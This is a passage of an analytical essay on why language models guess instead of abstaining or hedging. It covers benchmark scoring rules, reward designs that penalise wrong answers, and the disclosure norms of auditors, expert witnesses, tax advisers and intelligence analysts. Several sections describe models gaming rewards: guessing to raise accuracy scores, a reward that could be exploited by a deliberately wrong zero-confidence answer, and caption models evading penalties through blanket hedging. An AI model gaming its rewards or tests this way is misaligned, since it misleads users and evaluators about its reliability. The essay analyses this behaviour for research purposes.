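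The first step relies on a mathematical result about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The proof assumes a simplified setting, but the general point is hard to dispute. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for a wider audience, adds that a model can avoid falsehoods by abstaining, though it will then miss some questions it would have answered correctly.

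Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four public leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs. The exception was WildBench, where a language model scores responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while an answer with factual errors could get a 5 or 6. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and some less prominent tests reward admitting ignorance.

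The third step has the weakest support. Google and OpenAI have published their models' scores on several of these tests, so they apparently care about them. But Kalai and colleagues don't trace any model's guessing to a decision that a developer based on those scores.

When a test scores only accuracy, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, despite making almost four times as many errors. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5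 mini could answer at least as many questions correctly, and had scored lower in the first comparison because it abstained.

### How a penalty changes the best choice

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability p of being right will score, on average,

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4, so answering pays only if the model is more than 75% sure. If it is 60% sure that a client has six years to sue, answering would earn 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average, and it should abstain. If it is 80% sure, answering would earn 0.2, and it should answer. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50% and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. With no penalty, any guess is worth making. (The 2025 paper gives 2 as the penalty for a 75% threshold, but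 its own formula gives 3, which the 2026 paper uses.)

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every purpose, because a wrong answer about how many people a lift can carry is much worse than one about what an acronym stands for. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose adding penalties to existing tests and stating the penalty in each question, which they call an "open rubric". A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

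In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 |

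Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last on accuracy but second when the scoring includes a penalty of 1. The researchers used each model's default settings, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on the scoring rule.

When the questions included the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero on average, which is worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have done.

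Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. This lowered every model's accuracy when the questions didn't mention scoring, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 for errors, it raised every model's score. They take this as evidence for open rubrics, but a penalty of 1 favoured the method even when the questions didn't mention the penalty, so the penalty itself seems to matter more than stating it. The method also raised scores slightly when the questions stated that errors carried no penalty, but for that test the researchers had changed it to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

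### Tests that already penalise errors

A few current measures penalise wrong answers. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The Omniscience Index, from the company Artificial Analysis, also subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Both make guessing worthwhile when a model is more than 50% confident. That threshold is too low for questions about medical doses, but it is much better than having no threshold.

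SimpleQA's F-score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions the model attempted. It penalizes wrong answers only weakly, because a guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-5 mini's results above give an F-score of 0.23, so the model would gain from any guess with more than a 12% chance of being right. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but accuracy is the main score. Calibration error can't replace a penalty for wrong answers, since a model that gets everything wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

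The website Live in the Future gives 2026 results from Artificial Analysis's test, which includes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model fails to get right, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, so GPT-5.5 was much more inclined to guess than the other two. GPT-5.5 got 57% of all the questions right and about 37% wrong, so it would score about 20 on right minus wrong. It gave about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one, not the 1.51 "confident wrong answers" that Live in the Future reports after dividing 86 by 57. Newer models have since replaced all three.

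### The same rule as a training reward

A developer can also penalize wrong answers during reinforcement learning, a method Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call Reinforced Hesitation in *Honesty over Accuracy*. The model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong answer, so the confidence threshold for answering is again k/(1 + k).

They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which each character always lies or always tells the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

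Early in training with a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. This later fell to 10%, while the model continued to abstain on nearly all the hard ones. It seems to have learned which puzzles it could solve, since a general habit of refusing would have applied to both kinds.

They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics. A penalty of 1 nearly halved its errors, from 11.4% to 6.25%, and it still got 87.6% of the problems right, about one point fewer than without a penalty. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. Comparison with the model trained without a penalty suggests that about three quarters of the withheld answers would have been right. Abstaining can still make sense at that rate, because with a penalty of 10 an answer is worth giving only above 91% confidence.

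A system can recover many of these answers by passing a problem to a less cautious model whenever a more cautious one abstains. Doing this with the five mathematics models gave 90.0% accuracy and used an average of 1.58 models per problem.

Training may be necessary because stating the penalty doesn't always work. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models about penalties as high as 100 on mathematics, medicine and science questions, and the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. But Kalai and colleagues found that models did respond to stated penalties on SimpleQA. The results most likely differ because of the type of question, since a model may find it easier to recognise that an obscure name is unfamiliar than to notice a mistake in its own reasoning. The two studies also used different models.

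Training one model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states also proved difficult. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 for models trained separately for each penalty. This is a problem for open rubrics, which rely on one model being able to adjust its caution to the stated penalty. However, the evidence comes from a single small model.

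### Rewards for stated confidence

A developer can instead have the model give an answer together with a probability that it is right, and reward honest probabilities. The usual method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this from the ordinary point for a right answer:

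reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (stated probability − outcome)²

Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60% confidence, it loses 0.4² = 0.16 when it is right and 0.6² = 0.36 when it is wrong. Its average loss is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, so its average reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. If it states 95%, the average loss rises to about 0.36 and the reward falls to 0.24. If it states 50%, the reward is 0.35. For any true probability p and stated probability q, the average loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

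A model might try to cheat by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. It would then earn 0, whereas the honest answer earns 0.36. But a reward based only on the Brier score would give that wrong answer a perfect score.

The choice of penalty also matters. The logarithmic score, another common measure of honest probabilities, puts no upper limit on the loss for a confident error. If Damani and colleagues had used it here with natural logarithms, the honest answer would average 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is lower than the score for the deliberately wrong answer.

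They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
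|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers had a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers on both kinds of test. A model that always gives its confidence as 100% would get the same result. Its AUROC was also 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier reward raised AUROC to 0.69 on similar questions and 0.68 on the others, with almost no loss of accuracy.

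Most of this improvement came from the reward. The model trained only for right answers had a calibration error of 0.37 on similar questions, and prompting it to analyse its uncertainty reduced this only to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier reward had an error of 0.09 even without writing such an analysis. But its error on the other sets, 0.21, is still large, and Damani and colleagues found that it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same type of reward and also takes into account the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

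Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation with this kind of reward on competition mathematics. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and Reinforced Hesitation did better when errors were penalized heavily. The researchers trained both models themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. An advantage of stated confidence is that the developer doesn't have to fix the penalty in advance. If an assistant says it is 60% sure, someone settling a pub argument can accept the answer, while someone facing a court deadline can call a solicitor.

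### Why missing hedges need another explanation

The argument about tests explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it leaves out hedges when it answers. If the correct answer is "six years", a typical grader will also accept "I think it's six years". Multiple-choice tests are scored only on the chosen letter, and SWE-bench only runs the model's code. A model can therefore add any number of hedges to a correct answer without losing points.

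Kalai and colleagues write that right-or-wrong marking gives no credit to answers that express uncertainty. This is true when a model expresses uncertainty instead of answering, but a correct answer that includes a word like "probably" usually still gets credit. Such marking does discourage vagueness. In their example, someone unsure of a date is better off writing "September 30" than "Sometime in autumn", because only the exact date can earn a point. Tests may therefore help explain why models give precise figures they can't support. The bias of raters and reward models better explains why models leave out words like "probably".

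Penalties for wrong answers don't fix this either, because "probably six years" loses as many points as "six years" if the contract is a deed and six years is wrong. A model trained this way learns to abstain when unsure but has no reason to learn to hedge. To encourage hedged answers, a test would have to score them separately. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories are too simple and that tests should eventually cover phrases such as "I would guess".

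A developer could turn the ranking of outcomes in OpenAI's *Model Spec* into points. Suppose a plain right answer scored 1, a hedged right answer 0.8, "I don't know" 0, a hedged wrong answer -1 and a plain wrong answer -3. A model would then do best to answer plainly above about 91% confidence, hedge between 56% and 91%, and abstain below 56%. Different points would move these boundaries, but hedging would still be best over some range of confidence as long as it lost few points when the answer was right and saved many when it was wrong.

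### Hedging to avoid penalties

If hedging reduces the penalty for errors too much, a model can score well by hedging everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images in detail, takes steps to prevent this. A second model lists the differences between the new caption and a reference caption, then checks each one against the image to identify both false claims and missing details.

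Rewarding captions with a single overall score led to similar evasion. The captions became much shorter and contained fewer false claims, but left out more of what was in the image. When the judge had no reference caption, the model's score for stating the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 out of 100.

A caption can also avoid being wrong by saying "possibly a dog" or "a dog or a fox". *ClaimDiff-RL* has two defences against this. The judge counts a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite claim. The training program also counts vague phrases and multiplies the reward by

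exp(−c × the number of vague phrases above a free allowance)

The allowance depends on the caption's length, and c sets how severe the penalty is. If c were 0.1 and the allowance were two phrases, a caption with seven would lose about 39% of its reward.

The first defence is much better because it depends on what the image shows. The second penalises an honest description of a blurred photograph as much as an evasive description of a clear one, once both exceed the allowance. If a file contained eight doubtful dates, a similar rule for legal letters would discourage a model from marking the eighth.

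A Brier-type reward discourages blanket hedging without limiting the number of hedges. Suppose half of a model's claims have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 30% chance. If the model gives 60% confidence for every claim, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but its average penalty is 0.24 per claim. If it gives 90% for the first half and 30% for the second, the average penalty falls to 0.15. The model therefore gets a higher reward by identifying which of its claims are doubtful.

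Scoring rules are harder to apply to ordinary prose, because a developer would have to convert every hedge into a probability and know which claims are true.

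## What professions require when an opinion has limits

A scoring rule uses only the probability that the author gave a claim and whether the claim was true. Courts and regulators expect much more from someone who signs an opinion. An expert witness in England must tell the court what instructions she received, and an auditor must explain which evidence he couldn't get. Most of these duties apply however confident the author is.

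### Expert evidence in England

*Part 35* of the Ministry of Justice's Civil Procedure Rules makes helping the court an expert's main duty in English civil cases, overriding any obligation to whoever instructs or pays the expert. A Practice Direction from the ministry lists what the expert's report must contain.

Take the client whose delivery note has a blurred date. Suppose a document examiner concludes that it reads June 2021 and not June 2024. Among other things, her report must state:

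- the facts and instructions behind her opinion, including anything the solicitor told her to assume, such as that nobody had altered the scan
- which of the facts she knows herself
- who carried out any test, what their qualifications are and whether she supervised them, for example if a technician sharpened the image
- the range of opinion among experts, if there is one, and her reasons for her own view
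- any qualification to her opinion, if she can't give it without one

She must also make clear when a question falls outside her expertise, or when she has too little information for a definite opinion. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) adds that she should say if her opinion is provisional. If she later changes her mind on anything material, all the parties must be told.

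Finally, she signs a statement that the opinions are her "true and complete professional opinions". Anyone who makes a false statement in such a document without honestly believing it may face proceedings for contempt of court.

These rules don't require her to give a probability. She could write, "I read the year as 2021, but the scan is too coarse for me to rule out 2024, and I would need the original to be sure." The court would then know why she is unsure and what could resolve the doubt.

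### The auditor's grid

Auditors choose from a fixed set of opinions. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 705 (Revised June 2016)* (2016) requires an auditor to modify the usual clean opinion if they conclude that the accounts contain a material misstatement, or if they can't get enough evidence to conclude that there isn't one. A material misstatement is an error big enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts.

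The type of modified opinion then depends on whether the effects are *pervasive*. Effects are pervasive if the auditor judges that they spread beyond specific items in the accounts, or that they affect only specific items but could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts. Problems with disclosures are pervasive if those disclosures are fundamental to understanding the accounts.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
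|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose a company paid £5 million for stock that it could now sell for only £4 million, but still reports the stock at £5 million. International accounting standards require the lower figure, so the company has overstated its assets and its pre-tax profit by £1 million. If the rest of the accounts are sound, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts give a true and fair view "except for the effects of" this error. The auditor must also describe the error and quantify its effects, or state that quantifying them is impracticable. If the company had left its main subsidiaries out of the group accounts, nearly every figure would be wrong, and the auditor would give an adverse opinion, stating that the accounts do not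 give a true and fair view.

Suppose the company appointed the auditor too late to watch the annual stock count. This doesn't affect the opinion if the auditor can get enough evidence about the stock in another way. If not, and only the stock figure is in doubt, the auditor gives a qualified opinion with the words "except for the possible effects of". If a fire destroyed most of the accounting records, the auditor would have to issue a disclaimer of opinion, which states that the auditor gives no opinion on the accounts and explains why.

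An auditor gives a disclaimer of opinion only for a particular set of accounts and for stated reasons, so readers learn a great deal from it. Despite its name, it has little in common with a disclaimer such as "this is not legal advice".

The grid also separates ignorance from denial, which the table of hedges that Eikema and colleagues used to train their models does not. An auditor issues an adverse opinion when the evidence shows the accounts are wrong, and a disclaimer of opinion when there is too little evidence to judge.

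Auditors have little freedom to soften the wording of an opinion. They may not write that the accounts are fair "subject to" a problem because, under the standard, that phrase is not clear or forceful enough. If they give an adverse opinion or disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole, they generally can't give a clean opinion on one part of the accounts in the same report, because it would contradict the overall opinion. They must still describe any other problems they know of that would have required a modified opinion.

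In extremely rare cases, an auditor must disclaim an opinion despite having enough evidence about each uncertainty separately, because the uncertainties could interact. Scoring claims one at a time can't capture this problem. If a letter contains ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%, but that chance can't be calculated the same way when the claims depend on each other.

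These categories have been stable for a decade. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705 (Revised)* took effect for accounting periods ending on or after 15 December 2016. IAASA, Ireland's audit regulator, kept the same three types of modified opinion in its *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)*.

### Assumptions in legal opinions

A company that registers securities for sale to the public in the United States must file a lawyer's opinion that they are legally issued. It may also need an opinion on how the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), should treat them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates these sales, and its *Legality and Tax Opinions in Registered Offerings* (2011) explains which opinions its staff accept. The document gives the staff's views and is not a binding rule.

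The lawyer may assume that signatures are genuine and that copies match the originals, but not that the company legally exists or has enough authorised shares, because the lawyer can easily check those facts or the opinion is supposed to establish them. Similarly, a tax opinion can't begin "Assuming the registrant is a partnership" if investors need to know whether it is one.

The same test would improve advice about time limits. A solicitor who hasn't seen the contract can reasonably say, "If nobody signed this contract as a deed, you have six years." That answer is much less reasonable if the contract is in the solicitor's file, because the client is paying for an answer the solicitor could easily have made definite.

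A lawyer can also leave out whole subjects, within limits. For example, an opinion on whether shares are legal under state law can exclude federal law but not the court decisions that interpret the state's statute. SEC staff object to tax sections headed "certain" tax consequences, because the word suggests that the author may have left out something important. An author who can't reach an opinion on an important tax consequence should say so, explain why, and discuss the possible outcomes and the risks to investors.

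### Levels of comfort in tax opinions

Tax advisers use standard phrases to show how confident they are in an opinion. The strongest is a "will" opinion. When the law is unclear or conflicting, an adviser may write that a company "should" be taxed as a partnership, or that this is "more likely than not". SEC staff also expect the adviser to explain why a "will" opinion isn't possible and to describe how much uncertainty there is.

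The law firm Wood LLP's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before* gives rough percentages for the usual levels:

| Level | Chance that the position would succeed |
|---|---|
| Not frivolous | 10% to 20% |
| Reasonable basis | 20% or 25% |
| Substantial authority | about 40% |
| More likely than not | over 50% |
| Should | about 60% |
| Will | nearly assured |

Most of these figures are informal, though the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial understatement of income tax* defines "more likely than not" as a chance of more than 50%. It defines "substantial authority" instead by comparing the weight of the statutes, rulings and cases on each side, and allows two conflicting positions to both have it. Smith's *Tax opinion confidence levels* notes that "should" has no direct basis in the tax code or regulations. Tax Notes Federal's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* (2019) acknowledges that two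 competent advisers could choose different levels for the same position.

The levels exist partly because of penalties. A taxpayer who substantially understates their tax may owe a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, but generally not on a position that has substantial authority. A client can therefore benefit from advice that a position has only a 40% chance of success. The UNC Tax Summit's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022) lists defence against penalties and "a version of insurance" among the reasons for buying an opinion. The insurance is limited because a tax opinion doesn't bind the IRS or the courts, as the New York State Bar Association's *Report on Tax Opinions in Registered Offerings* (2012) explains.

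The percentages also assume that the IRS will examine the position, because the regulations don't let an adviser count the chance that it won't. If the IRS challenged one in 50 positions that each had a 40% chance of winning, clients would end up owing more tax only 1.2% of the time, so counting how many had to pay wouldn't show whether the adviser was well calibrated. The only useful evidence would come from positions tested on the merits, and those are probably not typical.

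### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence analysis

American intelligence agencies now have an official scale of the kind that Kent wanted. It is part of directive ICD 203, the ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued. Analysts can use either of two sets of terms, though the directive discourages mixing them:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
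|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen. Confidence is how well supported that judgment is, given the amount and quality of the evidence and the analyst's understanding of the subject. An analyst might give even odds both to a fair coin landing heads and to a candidate winning an election in a country with no polls. Confidence would be high for the coin and low for the election, where one good poll could greatly change the estimate.

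Analysts who give a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. For the blurred delivery note, they could write, "The date on the note is likely June 2021. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have seen only a scan." The client can tell from the second sentence that seeing the original might change the answer.

Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* criticises an estimate on Iran for stating only how confident its analysts were. They judged "with high confidence" that Iran would not be able to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. This told readers that the analysts trusted the basis for their judgment, but not how likely the outcome was, and the words "will not" made the forecast sound certain.

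The distinction has caused a lot of confusion in practice. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), in a 2019 paper the government released in 2024, argue that the same factors determine both measures. They consider it plausible to write with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but nonsensical to write with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade. They also found that agencies used different criteria for confidence levels, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

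Their example is convincing, but it applies mainly to the ends of the probability scale. Weak evidence can rarely justify a probability of 97%, so stating confidence as well adds little there. A probability near 50% could rest on excellent evidence or almost none, and readers need to know which.

*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026) proposes using confidence to calculate a single probability. The analyst starts with a base rate, meaning how often such events happen in comparable cases, and moves away from it only as far as confidence in the specific evidence allows. As a simple example, suppose coups follow 10% of similar crises but an analyst puts the chance at 60% this time. Weighting the two figures equally gives 35%, while giving the analyst's figure a weight of one tenth gives 15%. A single figure is easier to use, but on its own it no longer shows how easily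 new evidence could change it.

The directive also covers matters that neither measure captures. Analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should assess plausible alternatives and identify signs that would change their judgment. They shouldn't avoid a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

### Climate reports and radiology

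The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also gives its authors separate scales for likelihood and confidence. The likelihood scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). "Likely" means at least 66%, whereas American intelligence analysts can use the word for probabilities as low as 55%. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on both the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement. Disagreement therefore lowers the confidence rating, whereas an English expert has to report disagreement separately.

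Radiologists report mammogram results using BI-RADS, a system from the American College of Radiology. Each category links a level of suspicion to a next step. "Probably benign" means a chance of cancer of no more than 2%, and normally leads to a follow-up scan within months. A finding with at least a 95% chance of cancer calls for a biopsy. Another category means the assessment is incomplete and the patient needs more images, much like an auditor's disclaimer of opinion.

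Phrases such as "cannot exclude malignancy" are much less useful. A scan can rarely exclude cancer completely, so the phrase is true of almost every patient.

### What an author has to disclose

Together, these rules cover seven different things, though no single profession requires all of them in every opinion. A solicitor's letter about the time limit could include each one:

| What the author discloses | A professional example | In the solicitor's letter |
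|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief | An analyst uses the official probability scale | "The delivery note likely says June 2021." |
| Evidence seen | An expert lists the material she relied on | "I have read a scan of the note and your emails." |
| Work done and not done | An auditor explains why evidence was unavailable | "I have not seen the original note or the signed contract." |
| Assumptions | A tax adviser states the facts an opinion depends on | "I assume that nobody signed the contract as a deed." |
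| Rival views | An expert summarises the range of opinion | "The supplier may argue that time started to run earlier." |
| Permitted use | SEC staff insist that investors may rely on a filed opinion | "You may rely on this letter, but your insurer may not." |
| Who answers for it | An expert signs a statement of truth | The solicitor signs the letter by name. |

A calibration score measures only one item in the table, the degree of belief. A solicitor who never opened the file could be perfectly calibrated by quoting how often clients in similar disputes turn out to have six years.

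One could object that the other disclosures are unnecessary if the probability already takes account of the evidence, the assumptions and the rival views. But the reader may know something that the author doesn't. Suppose the solicitor thinks there is a 20% chance that the contract is a deed, and is 95% sure of the six-year limit if it isn't. She could write either of these:

- "There is a 76% chance that you have six years."
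- "If the contract is not a deed, I am 95% sure that you have six years."

Both versions could be perfectly calibrated, if the second is tested only on contracts that aren't deeds. But the second is far more useful to a client who can check the signed contract. If it isn't a deed, the client can be 95% sure of the limit, and if it is, the client knows the answer doesn't apply. With the first version, the client can be only 76% sure either way.

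The objection also leaves out the last two rows of the table, which cover who may rely on a letter and who is responsible if it is wrong. Neither affects whether the letter's claims are true, but both matter to the client because they determine whether anyone will have to make up for a mistake.

### Limitations that protect the author

Professional rules can also encourage useless warnings. American tax advisers used to add a standard notice to their letters and emails, saying that the client could not use the advice to avoid tax penalties. They did so because a set of rules known as Circular 230 imposed detailed requirements on "covered opinions", and an adviser could keep advice out of that category by including the notice.

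Advisers put the disclaimer on nearly everything because including it took almost no effort, while leaving it out could bring extra work or a breach of the rules. Meek quotes the US Treasury's complaint about the "unrestrained use of disclaimers on nearly every practitioner communication", and its observation that clients tended to ignore them. *New Principles Standard in Circular 230 Applauded as Covered Opinion Rules Die* (Freda, 2014) reports that Kathleen Ferrell, a tax lawyer, said the detailed rules had not produced better advice.

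The notice contained useful information about permitted use. A client who had bought an opinion as protection against penalties would need to know that it offered none. But clients had little reason to read the same notice when it appeared under an email arranging lunch.

The US Treasury's *Regulations Governing Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service* (2014) replaced the covered opinion rules with one standard for all written tax advice. Wan explains that advisers may still describe reasonable and accurate limits on their advice. For example, an adviser could still write "I have not considered state tax," and the client could then ask someone else about it.

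SEC staff go further and reject some protective wording. A tax opinion in a public offering can't state that it is "for informational purposes only" or tell investors to rely on their own advisers instead. It may still recommend that investors ask an adviser about their personal circumstances. This distinction seems sensible, because the opinion is meant to cover the tax treatment of the offering, not each investor's circumstances.

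A ban on protective wording can also remove useful facts. SEC staff allow a lawyer admitted only in Massachusetts to give an opinion on New York law, but the lawyer can't state in the opinion that they are not admitted there. The National Law Review's *Why Does SEC Staff Forbid Accurate Statements* objects that this statement would be true. The staff are presumably concerned that it would let the lawyer avoid full responsibility for the opinion. A better rule might allow the statement if the lawyer also accepted full responsibility, since investors could then judge the lawyer's experience without losing any protection.

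### Certainty in a divided field

An expert who is sure of her opinion may still have to qualify her report. Suppose the document examiner is 95% sure that the delivery note says 2021, but four of ten equally qualified examiners would read it as 2024. Under the Practice Direction, she must summarise both views and give reasons for her own. The disagreement doesn't have to make her less certain, and she shouldn't pretend that it has, because she must sign a statement that the report contains her true opinion.

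The disagreement is useful information for the court. If all ten examiners are 95% sure of their readings, at most six can be right, so on questions that divide them this way, their average confidence is at least 35 points higher than their accuracy. She may be one of the better examiners, but the court can't tell that from how certain she sounds. It has to look at her reasons, such as having compared the blurred digit with others in the same handwriting.

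She would score well on faithfulness if she wrote "The note says June 2021" without mentioning the other view, because those words match her confidence. She could also score well on calibration despite this omission if her record on other documents was good.

The duty is weakened because the Practice Direction doesn't specify how many experts must disagree before there is a "range of opinion". An expert who considers her rivals incompetent might report no range at all, while another might give one eccentric examiner as much space as nine who disagree. Stating roughly how many experts hold each view, and why, would help prevent both mistakes.

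When each side has its own expert, each expert is likely to point out what the other omits. The court can also direct the two to meet, and they must then sign a statement of where they agree and disagree, with short reasons. When both sides instruct a single joint expert, they can send written questions, but there may be no second expert to point out a missing view. The court therefore considers whether experts are likely to disagree before allowing only one.

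## Applying professional norms to documents drafted by AI

An examiner who leaves a rival view out of her report knows whether she looked for one. If a language model drafts the report from her two-line brief, it has no information about whether she looked, or whether she saw the original delivery note or only a scan. It can still write a fluent paragraph that sounds suitably cautious.

### What a model can't know from the brief

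The case for distrusting the qualifications in such a draft has four steps:

1. A professional qualification reports facts about the author's work, evidence and judgment, as in "I have not seen the original note."
2. A model that drafts from a brief has those facts only if someone provides them.
3. Where the brief doesn't mention them, the model either leaves the qualification out or writes one that is common in documents of that kind.
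4. Whoever signs the document vouches for every qualification in it, so the signer has to supply or check each one.

The first step is too broad, because not every qualification is about the author. A model may have learned in training that contracts made by deed have a longer time limit, so it can write "unless the contract is a deed" without knowing anything about the solicitor's work. It may also know the main competing views on a subject. But it can't know which papers the solicitor read, what she didn't check or how sure she is.

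A document drafted for someone else to sign should express the signer's confidence, but most research on hedging tries to match a model's words to the model's own confidence. Suppose the examiner is 95% sure that the delivery note says 2021. Given the same scan, the model reads 2021 in only 12 of 20 samples and writes "probably". That hedge matches the model's confidence but understates the opinion that the examiner has to sign as her own. The model's uncertainty may be a good reason for her to check the note again, but it belongs in a message to her, not in the report.

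When a model fills a gap with stock wording, the result can be empty or false. "My opinion is based on the material available to me" gives the court no information because it is true of every report. If an expert signs a report containing "I examined the note under magnification" and she didn't do so, she has signed a false statement.

### A paragraph of expert opinion, before and after

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind a model might write if the brief said only that the examiner reads the date as June 2021:

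> In my professional opinion, the delivery note is dated June 2021. The final digit is clearly consistent with a "1", and the available evidence strongly supports this date, though some uncertainty remains. I base this opinion on my examination of the materials provided and on my professional experience.

It sounds like an expert's report, but nearly every phrase stands in for something that the court needs to know:

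| In the draft | What is missing |
|---|---|
| "careful examination of the delivery note" | Whether she saw the original or a scan, what she did with it and who helped |
| "it is dated June 2021" | How sure she is, and whether another date is possible |
| "clearly consistent with a '1'" | Whether the digit is also consistent with a "4", and what she compared it with |
| "no examination can be entirely free of uncertainty" | Any doubt about this note, since the phrase is true of every examination |
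| "the available evidence strongly supports" | Whether other examiners disagree, and why |
| "the materials provided to me" | A list of the materials, and anything the solicitor told her to assume |
| No wording at all | Who may rely on the opinion, and who answers for it |

Only the examiner can fill most of these gaps. Once she has done so, the paragraph might read:

> I read the date on the delivery note as June 2021. I am confident of this, but cannot rule out June 2024. I have seen only a scan, which a technician sharpened under my supervision, and the claimant's solicitor told me to assume that nobody had altered it. The last digit of the year matches the other 1s in the same handwriting more closely than the 4s. Two of the five examiners in my laboratory read it as a 4, because of a faint diagonal mark that I take to be a crease. The original would show whether the mark is ink. This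 opinion is for the court, and I sign the statement of truth below.

The new version is about twice as long, but the court can act on it because the judge now knows that the dispute depends on one faint mark and that somebody should find the original.

A model could have written the second paragraph as easily as the first if the examiner had given it her notes. When she gives it little information, the most useful thing it can do is ask her questions, such as "Did you see the original?", and leave a visible gap in the draft until she answers. She is much more likely to notice a gap than a plausible sentence.

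### Agents that keep a record of their work

An agent can open files, run searches and keep a log of what it did, so it doesn't have to rely on a brief for all the facts that a qualification reports.

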